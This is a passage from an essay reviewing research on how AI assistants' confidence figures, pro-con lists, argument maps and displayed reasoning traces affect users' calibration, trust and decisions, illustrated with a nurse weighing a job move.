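
An AI can therefore be well calibrated and still make its users worse calibrated. The 80% accurately described the AI's own answers, but many participants seem to have let it influence how they rated theirs. More accurate people tended to be slightly more confident in the first stage, but not in the second or third. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with larger calibration errors were more likely to stick with a wrong answer after the AI gave the right one.

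Half the participants found out after each profile whether they had been right, and this weakened the effect. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's during the joint stage (d = −0.32, compared with −0.53 for those without feedback), and by the final stage it was no longer significantly closer than at the start. Without feedback, the effect persisted (d = −0.41). Feedback probably weakened the effect because it gave people a record of their own mistakes, which was a better guide to how confident they should be than the AI's percentages. Users of an ordinary assistant seldom have such a record, especially for decisions like the nurse's.

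Koch (2026) cites this experiment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, when calling the transfer of confidence from AI to people "a robust mechanism". That seems too strong, because no group did all three stages without an AI. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so practice alone might have raised their confidence towards its level. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice would not obviously explain. A better test would give one group an AI with an average confidence of 60% and another group an AI with an average of 90%. The final stage also took place in the same session, so the experiment measured people's confidence only minutes after they had used the AI.

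Even if the effect is real, it shows only that people adopted the AI's level of confidence, not that they acquired a habit of thinking in probabilities. They had used the percentage slider since the first profile, before they encountered the AI, and had no other way to answer. To detect a new habit, a researcher would have to let people explain their later judgments however they liked and see whether they mentioned percentages unprompted.

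### Learning to forecast

Training can help people use percentages better. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, recruited more than 2,000 people to predict world events. Overall, they were moderately overconfident, and events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that the project showed even a one-hour training session could markedly reduce this overconfidence.

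A much shorter lesson can also help. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials. Most of the judgments were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Answering 50% to everything would have given them a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and about two-thirds of them did worse than that. Before starting, a randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their average score was 0.274, which was better than the control group's 0.291 but still worse than 0.25. Nearly all of the improvement came from expressing less certainty.

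Those officials answered the questions straight after the briefing, so nobody knows how long they retained the lesson. The researchers running the Good Judgment Project repeatedly asked forecasters for percentages. Both cases show that people can improve at a numerical task while someone is asking them to do it. They don't show whether a trained forecaster would also think in percentages at home, about her father's illness for example.

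In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model assistant to consult as they liked. Two of the assistants ran on a leading model. One was instructed to forecast well, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates, meaning how often events of that type usually happen. People with either one were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model offered no numerical predictions.

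The improvement may not be due to the numbers, because the control group also had a less capable model and no discussion of the forecasts. The good assistant and the deliberately flawed one produced similar gains, which makes it even harder to tell what helped. Since people had the assistant available throughout, the result only shows its effect while they had access to it.

### Numbers or words

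People understand phrases such as "likely" or "a fair chance" differently, so an assistant that uses them instead of percentages may be misunderstood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, 2018) mentions a general who worked on the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and still regretted, sixteen years later, that he hadn't insisted on figures. He believed that one of the key misunderstandings in the project was over what the Joint Chiefs of Staff had meant by "fair".

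Organisations that prefer words to numbers sometimes publish lists of what each word means. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, drew up lists based on evidence of how people use the terms. Readers understood these better than the official lists of the UN's climate panel and of American and British intelligence bodies. So badly chosen definitions cause some of the confusion, and better ones can reduce it.

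Numbers have their own drawback when people have to produce them. Friedman and colleagues asked 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online to judge the chances of 35 statements about foreign affairs, most of them matters of fact. Some answered in percentages, while others chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers converted every answer to the same coarse scale to score the two groups fairly.

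The people who used percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% in the online group, because they made more extreme judgments than their knowledge justified. The difference came mainly from the weakest judges, and among people with better-than-average scores it was not statistically significant. Other ways of scoring the phrases gave smaller gaps, between 4% and 8% in two of the checks.

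Friedman and colleagues suggest that the phrases may keep people's estimates lower. Somebody who feels sure but wants to admit a little doubt might start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas a person choosing from the list might pick "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities. They leave open whether people were thinking differently or just responding to a different scale. This question is crucial to whether formats influence thought, because if the scale is responsible, the nurse could have exactly the same doubts in both cases and merely report them differently.

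Friedman's later, larger study also collected a random subset of answers in words, and he concluded that this had no meaningful effect on the results. The two findings do not entirely conflict, since people can be overconfident in both formats and somewhat more so in one. But the later result makes it unlikely that switching from percentages to words would eliminate overconfidence.

The wording around a chatbot's answer also matters. Koch describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which 301 people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If four fluent paragraphs precede a stated "60%", readers may therefore be more confident in the answer than that number warrants. Koch recommends that assistants express their confidence in calibrated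 numbers instead of fluent prose, to discourage people from relying on them too much. That is sensible for managing trust in the AI, but the income experiment suggests that a calibrated number can still distort people's confidence in themselves.

### False precision

The oldest complaint about percentages is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal's leading textbook on intelligence, which warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". On this view, a minister who reads "65%" will assume it was calculated, feel safer than she should, and act without looking for more evidence.

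Defenders of numbers reply that a probability is a quantity whether or not anyone writes it down. An analyst who writes "likely" has some rough range in mind, and the reader has to guess it. A figure can be subjective and approximate, and the analyst can say so. Vague language adds uncertainty about what the analyst meant without removing the uncertainty about the event.

Friedman and colleagues also tested whether numbers make people rash. They gave officials and members of the public fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages, with the risks expressed in either words or numbers. Among members of the public, surveyed online, those who saw numbers rated their support 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale and were more willing to wait for further information. In the main group of 208 officials, the overall drop in support was 0.10 points and not statistically significant. A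 second group of 199 officials, who read only about the raid, reacted in the same way as the public, but more strongly. Numbers did not consistently increase support in any group, so the results gave no evidence for the fear that they encourage rash action.

However, a simpler explanation for some of the apparent caution may be that the two versions conveyed different odds. In the raid scenario, the researchers translated "unlikely" as 35% when describing the risk to civilians. An earlier study, whose figures they use elsewhere in the paper, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, and "likely" and "very likely" to mean slightly more than the 65% and 80% in the numerical version. The raid may therefore have seemed less likely to succeed and more likely to kill bystanders to readers of the numbers than it did to readers of the words. The word version did include a scale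 showing the order of the seven phrases, which may have narrowed the difference.

The complaint about false precision is strongest where nobody will check the numbers. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has a long record of rainy and dry days to check against. An assistant that tells the nurse she has a 70% chance of being glad she moved probably has no such record, and "glad" is too vague to score. Writing 71.4% would be worse, because nothing the assistant knows about her could justify the extra digits.

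It would help her to know that the estimate relies on a few sentences she typed, and how much it depends on whether her partner finds work. Rounding the figure or replacing it with "probably" wouldn't tell her either of these things.

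## Pro-con lists and argument maps

A pro-con list gives the reasons that a bare figure like 70% leaves out. The best-known instructions for using one come from Benjamin Franklin. The scientist Joseph Priestley had asked him for advice on whether to leave Leeds and become librarian to Lord Shelburne. In *Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley*, Franklin replied that he knew too little to say what Priestley should do, but could tell him how to decide. He thought hard decisions were difficult mainly because the reasons for and against don't all come to mind at once, so a person leans one way and then the other as different reasons occur to them.

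Franklin's remedy was to draw a line down half a sheet of paper, head the columns "Pro" and "Con", and note down reasons as they occurred to him over three or four days. Then he estimated how much each one weighed. If a pro weighed as much as a con, he crossed out both, and if it weighed as much as two cons together, he crossed out all three. The reasons that remained showed him which side was heavier. He waited another day or two in case he thought of anything important, and then decided. He admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra, but he believed that the exercise improved his judgment and made him less likely to act rashly.

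Priestley took almost six months to decide and then accepted the post, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks. Charles Darwin later used a similar two-column list to decide whether to marry, and he chose to marry. Neither story shows that the lists helped, since nobody knows what either man would have done without them.

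### Counting and weighing

Weighing the items matters because the longer column can easily have less total weight. Suppose the nurse's AI assistant adds two small attractions to the list, a newer hospital and a livelier city. The nurse gives each £1,000 a year one point and weights the other items by comparison.

| For moving | Weight | Against moving | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward does the work she wants | 6 | Her partner must find a new job | 6 |
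| Higher pay | 6 | Higher rent | 4 |
| Newer hospital | 1 | Her father is ill | 10 |
| Livelier city | 1 | | |
| **Four reasons** | **14** | **Three reasons** | **20** |

Counting the reasons favors moving, four to three, but weighting them favors staying, 20 points to 14. Franklin's method also favors staying, and she doesn't have to add up whole columns to use it. She crosses out the ward and her partner's job, which balance, and can then see that her father alone outweighs everything left on the other side.

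She can still count the same reason twice when she weighs the items. Suppose instead that her father is well and we ignore the two small attractions. The pay and the ward come to 12 points, and the rent and her partner's job to 10, so she should go. Now the assistant adds "the cost of living is higher there" to the cons, and she gives it 4 points because it sounds serious. But only the rent is higher in the new city, so she has counted £4,000 twice, and staying now wins by 14 to 12. Crossing out equal items won't reveal the mistake either, because the duplicates are in the same column and she would only be comparing items in opposite columns. To find it, she would have to ask whether the cost of living would still worry her if the rent were the same in both cities.

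An assistant can do the first part of Franklin's work in seconds by showing the nurse a dozen considerations together. This solves what he thought was the main problem. But an ordinary list is unweighted, so she still has to weigh the items, look for duplicates, cross out those that balance, and wait to see if she has forgotten any. If she skips these steps, she may simply count the items or go by which column looks fuller.

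The nurse could ask the assistant to supply the weights, but it would have to guess how much her father matters to her. Franklin also had an advantage because the motives he listed had occurred to him over several days, which gave him some reason to think he cared about them. The nurse may never have thought about the livelier city until she saw it on the screen.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

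People who write their own lists can go wrong too, because some reasons are much easier to write down than others. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) studied this with 49 college students, who tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. The correlation between the students' rankings and those of trained tasters was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed the jams (1 would be perfect agreement) and only 0.11 for those who had.

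In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of a control group. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, whereas rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. If rating many attributes does have this effect, a large comparison table from an assistant could obscure a difference that the user had seen clearly.

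Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't obviously a mistake, since someone who likes the cheap one can buy it and be happy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so they tested whether people were happy with their own choices later.

Forty-three female undergraduates looked at five posters. Two showed paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". A randomly chosen group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, with half a page for each, and knew that they wouldn't have to hand in their answers. The control group wrote about their studies and career plans. All the students then rated the posters. Afterward, the experimenter offered each student a poster to take home and left the room while she chose.

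In the control group, 20 of 21 students (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 students (64%) who had analysed their reasons. About 25 days later, a different experimenter telephoned and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation on the combined measures. When they chose their posters, they had liked them as much as the control group liked theirs, so their disappointment developed later.

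Wilson and colleagues suggest that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give ones that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. Saying that a cat poster is funny, for example, is much easier than saying what is good about a Monet. The students' notes fit this account. On average, they listed about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, although the control group overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. The attitude implied by each student's reasons also had an average correlation of 0.93 with her later ratings.

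In the nurse's case, the extra rent is easy to state, but her dread of leaving may be hard to put into words even if she has good reasons for it. An assistant working only from what she types is likely to have the same bias, since it can list only what she or it can express. This is an extrapolation, because the students wrote out their own reasons instead of being given a list. The experiments tested the effect of explaining a preference and didn't isolate the two-column format.

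The jam study is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks point out in the MIT Press Reader that most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have been explaining faded or muddled memories. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Students might also have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. The poster experiment reduces this last concern, because the students believed nobody would read their reasons and chose their posters in private.

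However, the poster study's explanation doesn't fully account for its results. If people were disappointed because their reasons had led them to the wrong poster, those who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as the control group. On average, they were less happy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this part of their explanation properly, partly because so few students chose a humorous poster. The three experiments had consistent results, but Wilson worked on all of them, and two had fewer than fifty participants. Independent replications with several hundred people would be more useful than another variation on these experiments.

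The results also don't apply to every decision. Wilson and colleagues found that the effect on satisfaction was concentrated among students who had taken few art courses, although the difference between the more and less knowledgeable students was not itself statistically significant. They also doubt that analysing reasons would mislead anyone about a can opener, because the reasons people can state for liking one are probably the real ones. Most big decisions, including the nurse's, involve some reasons that are easy to state accurately, as with the can opener, and some that are not, as with the Monet. The nurse can safely list money because it is the first kind.

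If their explanation is right, it is evidence against a lasting change in how people judge things. The students' new way of judging posters seems to have worn off within weeks, and they regretted their choices because their usual taste had returned. Wilson and colleagues also mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. A list can therefore influence a choice whose consequences last for years, even if the person goes back to judging things as before.

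### Leaving it to the unconscious

Some psychologists have gone further than Wilson and Schooler and argued that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them. Ap Dijksterhuis's theory of unconscious thought holds that the mind can weigh many features at once while a person's attention is elsewhere. In the usual experiment, people read about several imaginary cars, each with ten or more good and bad features, and the features appear on a screen one at a time. Some people then think about the cars for a few minutes while others do a puzzle. In an early study with four cars, 60% of the distracted people chose the best one, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated, which is the rate expected from guessing.

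Other researchers often failed to get this result. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) looked for the conditions under which it would appear and reported further failures. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reported a much larger test, with 399 students, under the conditions that the theory's supporters had identified as most favourable. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word-search puzzle. Distraction gave no advantage. The paper also pooled the earlier studies and found positive results only in small ones.

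Dijksterhuis rejected the pooled analysis. He told Scientific American that it had left out some earlier experiments and would have reached a different conclusion if it had included them all. This objection doesn't affect the new experiment, which is the stronger evidence.

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is no substitute for doing the thinking. That seems right for tricky decisions, but the failure of the distraction experiments doesn't refute Wilson and Schooler. A person could be wrong to leave a decision to the unconscious and still be misled by the reasons that are easiest to say. The experiments are also a poor test of Franklin's advice, because people in the deliberation group had to remember dozens of facts about the cars without notes. Franklin recommended writing things down so that people wouldn't have to hold them in memory.

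### Lists with facts and values added

Medicine has far more evidence about structured help with decisions. Patient decision aids are materials for people choosing between treatments or deciding whether to have a screening test. At a minimum, they state the decision, give evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters to them. Working out what matters is at least part of the step that an assistant's plain list omits.

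*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the medical research organisation Cochrane, pooled 209 randomised trials comparing these aids with usual care. The trials covered 107,698 people and 71 decisions, from heart treatments to joint replacements. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options, were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The reviewers have high confidence in the first two results and moderate confidence in the third.

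The aids also made patients feel better informed and clearer about their values, and fewer patients left the decision to their doctor. Patients who used the aids regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did. This is reassuring after the poster experiment, but the students in that experiment had already seen everything relevant about the posters, while patients choosing an operation need new facts, many of which are easy to write down.

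These are good results for decision aids, but they show little about the effect of format alone. Patients in usual care sometimes received general information and sometimes nothing, so patients with an aid often had more information as well as a better layout. A plain page of the same facts might have produced much of the gain in knowledge. To isolate the effect of layout, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts and the same questions about their values in different layouts.

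The review also can't show whether patients learned a way of deciding. It includes measures of their choices, their confidence, whether they kept to a treatment and their health afterward, but not of how they later approached a different decision without an aid. For example, a woman who used an aid to choose a cancer treatment might or might not ask the same questions about benefits, harms and values when her mother needs a care home.

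### Learning to build argument maps

An argument map shows how reasons combine, which lists and most decision aids do not. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) gives exact rules for drawing one. Each box contains a claim, written as a single sentence. A reason is a set of claims that together make a conclusion more believable, and an objection is a set that makes it less believable. Claims belong to the same reason if each needs the others to support the conclusion, and are separate reasons if each supports it independently. A dashed border marks a hidden premise, a claim that the argument relies on but nobody has stated.

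The nurse's finances show why these rules matter. A map combines the higher pay and the higher rent, which the list had set against each other, into one reason for believing that she would be better off. The argument also needs a hidden premise, that nothing else about the household's income or costs would change. Her partner's job is an objection to that premise. Once she has written the premise down, she can see that the questions about his job and about money are largely the same. The duplicate from the earlier list would also be easier to spot, because the rent would be the only item under "the cost of living is higher."

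Cullen and colleagues tested whether students who learn to draw argument maps become better at reading arguments in ordinary prose. This is close to a direct test of whether people carry over what they learn from a format.

The course was a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took it in seven classes of fifteen. They spent at least ten hours a week analysing arguments. In class, they worked in twos and threes, using software to map passages from philosophy papers. At home, they mapped new passages, revised their maps after getting help, and then received detailed written comments. For the first four weeks they filled in gaps in ready-made maps, and after that they built their own. The instructors rarely explained what a text meant, because they wanted the students to work it out.

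The comparison group consisted of 56 first-year students who didn't take the seminar. The researchers mainly approached people who had been interested in it but hadn't got a place. Both groups took a logical reasoning test from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start of the semester and a different version 85 days later. The test's texts and questions were very different from those in the seminar.

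Seminar students improved by 2.6 questions. The others improved by 0.48, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between these gains was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. Seminar students started slightly behind and so had more room to improve, but their advantage was still about 1.5 questions after the researchers adjusted for this.

Cullen and colleagues also compared essays on the same topics by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large introductory philosophy course. A marker scored the essays for structure, accuracy and understanding without knowing who had written them or what the study was about. The seminar students scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 15 of them, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

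This is better evidence of lasting learning than the evidence on pro-con lists, since the students applied their skill to ordinary text. But it doesn't show that the maps were responsible. The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. More importantly, the comparison students didn't spend ten hours a week on argument analysis of any kind. A seminar with the same texts, small groups and detailed comments, but with written outlines instead of diagrams, might have worked just as well. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe laboratory experiments they had begun that compare diagrams with matched prose.

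There are other reasons to suspect that the teaching mattered a great deal. Cullen and colleagues mention earlier mapping courses that produced only slight gains on the LSAT, although students improved about three times as much on a different, less reliable test of critical thinking. If the diagrams accounted for most of the benefit, those courses should have done better. *Argumentative Reasoning* (Ricco, 2025), a review of research on how people learn to argue, links skill in argument to better academic results, whether the skill comes from natural development or targeted training. So practice at arguing may help even without diagrams.

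The second LSAT test came at the end of the semester, so its results don't show how long the improvement lasted or what the students did in their heads. The students may have pictured a map as they read each passage, as abacus pupils picture beads, or they may have become more careful readers who no longer thought about maps. Many reported using the technique in their other courses, which suggests that at least some had adopted the format. A researcher could check by giving former students a difficult article and a blank sheet of paper a year later, and seeing whether they drew a map.

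### Reading an assistant's map

A user who asks an assistant for a map normally gets a finished one. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how well finished maps work. Its system, Graphionale, presents a language model's reasons for an answer as an argument map. Users can open and close branches, and each box shows a few key words, which users can hover over to see the full text.

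The researchers recruited 204 people online and randomly assigned them to read either maps or text. The text contained the same full statements as the maps, with headings and bullet points, so the experiment comes much closer than the decision aid trials to changing only the format. However, the maps hid most of their wording until readers asked for it, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

Some participants worked on verbal puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order from a set of clues, and others on visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing figure in a pattern. Each person did 15 puzzles, giving their own answer first, then reading the AI's reasoning, after which they could change their answer. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

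The maps helped on verbal puzzles. People who saw them followed the AI to a wrong answer 14 percentage points less often than people who read text, and when the AI was wrong they reached the right answer 13 points more often. On hard puzzles these differences were 20 and 18 points, while on easy ones there was no clear benefit. The maps did harm on visual puzzles, where people who saw them rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often and, when the AI was wrong, found the right answer 23 points less often.

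Participants' opinions contradicted these results. Those with verbal puzzles found the maps less satisfying and more tiring than text, and thought they had learned less. Those with visual puzzles found the maps more engaging and helpful, and spent about 28 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 37 for people reading text. An assistant that chose its formats by user ratings would therefore have chosen the wrong one for both kinds of puzzle.

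Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the map fits the problem. An argument map shows which statement supports which, which is what someone checking a verbal deduction needs to know. But checking a visual pattern requires looking at the picture, and the map draws attention away from it. This is consistent with Larkin and Simon's argument that a diagram helps when it groups the facts needed for the next step.

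The kinds of mistake the AI made suggest a more specific explanation. When the researchers checked a sample of maps supporting wrong answers, they found that maps for verbal puzzles tended to contain bad inferences from true statements, while maps for visual puzzles more often contained false statements about the picture. A map lets the reader see the claims and the conclusion side by side and notice when one doesn't follow from the other, but a false claim looks the same on the map as a true one. The nurse, for example, couldn't tell from her map whether employers in the new city were hiring.

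The maps also seemed to help mainly people who enjoy thinking hard. On verbal puzzles, participants who scored above average on a short questionnaire about this enjoyment followed wrong reasoning less often when they saw maps. The other participants showed no reliable difference. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits what Salomon and colleagues observed about attentive and inattentive users of Learning Tool.

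All of these effects were measured while participants had the AI's reasoning in front of them, as they did for every puzzle. The researchers didn't test them afterwards without it. A later test probably wouldn't have found much change, since the session took 47 minutes on average, compared with about 120 hours of practice in the Princeton seminar.

Apart from the difference in practice, building a map involves decisions that a reader never has to make. The Princeton students had to decide what the author was trying to prove, whether two claims worked together or separately, and what the author had left unsaid. They often made mistakes, such as splitting one reason into two or overlooking an important assumption, and the instructors' comments showed them where. Someone reading a finished map can understand all of it without finding out whether she could have made those decisions herself.

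An assistant could leave some of the work to the user. It might draw the nurse's map with the hidden premises blank and ask her to supply them, as in the exercises from the first weeks of the seminar. Wang and colleagues propose editable maps, so that a person could change a step and have the model re-evaluate what follows from it. But correcting one box in a finished map is much easier than working out the boxes from a page of prose, and the Princeton students needed four weeks of filling in gaps before they moved on to that.

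## Step-by-step reasoning shown to the user

Users normally have to ask for a pro-con list or an argument map, but assistants often show step-by-step reasoning without being asked. Developers first adopted it to improve models' answers, not to inform readers. In 2022, researchers found that just adding "let's think step by step" to a question could make a model write out intermediate steps. Developers later trained models to write much longer chains of thought, in which they may try several approaches and check their own work. Products then began to display some of this text, which users could read as an explanation.

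*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) lists two dozen methods for getting answers from a model, most of which make it reason in steps. The inventors of nearly all these methods judged them by whether the model's answers were right. A method can pass that test and still produce steps that do little to help a person check the answer.

### Traces, summaries and explanations

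The reasoning on a user's screen may be a raw trace (the text the model generated before answering), a short, readable summary of that trace, or an explanation written afterwards to justify the answer. All three can look like a record of the model working through the problem.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed users what seemed to be summaries of the reasoning, whereas DeepSeek R1 makes its raw trace available. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps. In its survey, eight out of nine people said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, but all nine were experienced users of reasoning models, and casual users may look much less often.

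Even a raw trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers have found that models sometimes leave out a consideration that influenced them and can reach a correct answer after a trace that contains mistakes. A summary of the trace may omit further details.

Palod and colleagues compared the effects of these texts on 125 high-school graduates, who each judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answers were wrong half the time. People who saw only the answer could barely tell, accepting 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. These figures were 75% and 54% with the raw trace, 74% and 58% with an explanation arguing for the answer, and 68% and 47% with an explanation arguing both for and against it.

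Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't show this for traces, since people who read traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The two-sided explanation, which is close to a pro-con list, seemed to help people spot wrong answers the most. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

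Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the raw trace. Yet a different model had written that explanation after the first model answered. Evidently, people can feel that they have seen how an answer was reached when they haven't.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

If the nurse forgot to mention her ill father, an assistant could reason through sensible steps that left him out. She would then have to notice the gap and give her own knowledge enough weight. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes this harder.

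The researchers recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each person judged 40 candidates, with a record of ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted the most of the three in the formula that set the correct answers. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. They designed the task so that people who knew the fit rating should be more accurate than the AI.

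Participants first decided on each candidate without help, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions at both stages. A randomly chosen third of participants saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another third read one paragraph of reasoning, and the rest read three. In one example of the short version, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate with little education and moderate experience because the firm had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education.

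When participants knew the fit rating, they agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. The effect was smaller for the first 20 candidates, when participants knew no more than the AI. Agreement for those candidates was 88.7% with no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning.

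The fit rating made all three groups more accurate. Between the two halves of the experiment, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points for those who saw extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning leads people to trust the AI too much and so make less use of what only they know.

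The experiment was large and assigned people to groups at random, so the increase in agreement is fairly convincing. But the increase is less than one extra agreement in 20 candidates, and "crowds out" is a strong phrase for people who still gained at least 15 points from their private knowledge. The smaller gain is also partly due to a higher starting point. Deferring to the AI was usually wise in the first half, and people who read its reasoning deferred more, so they were slightly more accurate and had less to gain in the second half.

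### Why three paragraphs persuaded no more than one

Research on persuasion has generally found that more elaborate arguments are more convincing, so Chen and colleagues were surprised that length made so little difference. They didn't test why, but judging from their materials, it may be because the extensive version added no new evidence. It gave the same reason as the brief version and then two more for the same verdict, all based on the same ten decisions and two ratings. For the candidate in the example, the two added reasons were that the firm had hired people with so little education only when they had the most experience, and that the candidate resembled others the firm had rejected.

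Someone who accepted the first comparison would learn little from the other two. The extra paragraphs also wouldn't address the concern of a user who doubted the verdict because the AI didn't know about personality fit.

Another possibility is that people take any visible reasoning as a sign of competence, so one plausible paragraph persuades them whatever it says. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people a fluent paragraph that gives no real reason. If they agreed with the AI as often as people who read a good reason, the mere presence of a paragraph would explain the agreement.

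The result may not apply to raw traces, because Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the original reasoning into short texts and told it to give a clear and unambiguous decision in the brief version. A real trace often contains doubts and changes of direction, which might have made readers more cautious. Length may also affect confidence without changing what people decide. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, whereas Chen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with a recommendation.

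### Looking for a mistake in the steps

Steps can also help by giving the reader something to check. Lim and colleagues compared how well people could check reasoning in six formats. The first gave an answer with almost no reasoning, and the second gave a plain chain of steps. The third showed a chain whose answer had won a vote among several attempts, along with the level of agreement. The other three set out a plan before carrying it out, divided the problem into subproblems, or applied a general template to the case.

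The researchers used arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and questions that required facts from several passages. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then inserted one mistake into some of the traces, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, each worked on three problems in all six formats. They looked for the important steps in the first problem and for mistakes in the second, and rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in the third.

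| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the flawed step | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain chain | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Chain chosen by vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
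| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

The plain chain did best on every measure except overall preference. Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred plans and subproblems, although these formats led them to see more mistakes that weren't there.

Participants only slightly preferred the plan, which 13 people chose, compared with 11 each for the plain chain and the subproblems. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people correctly named the plain chain, 9 named the subproblems, and 6 named the plan. Many participants therefore seem to have known which format was best for checking, even if they liked another one better overall.

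People may like a plan because it gives them an overview, but an overview is hard to check. If an assistant tells the nurse that it will first compare the money and then consider her family, that sentence contains no arithmetic for her to check, and the subtraction that follows may still be wrong. The plan also gives her more text to compare with the steps, and she could mistake a harmless difference in wording for an error. In a plain chain, she can check each step against the one before. Subproblems also have headings and divisions, but people found the flawed step in them almost as often as in the plain chain, perhaps because each subproblem ends in its own small answer.

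Dividing the reasoning into plans or subproblems didn't help participants agree on which step led most directly to the answer. Lim and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.30 for plain chains, 0.26 for plans and 0.19 for subproblems.

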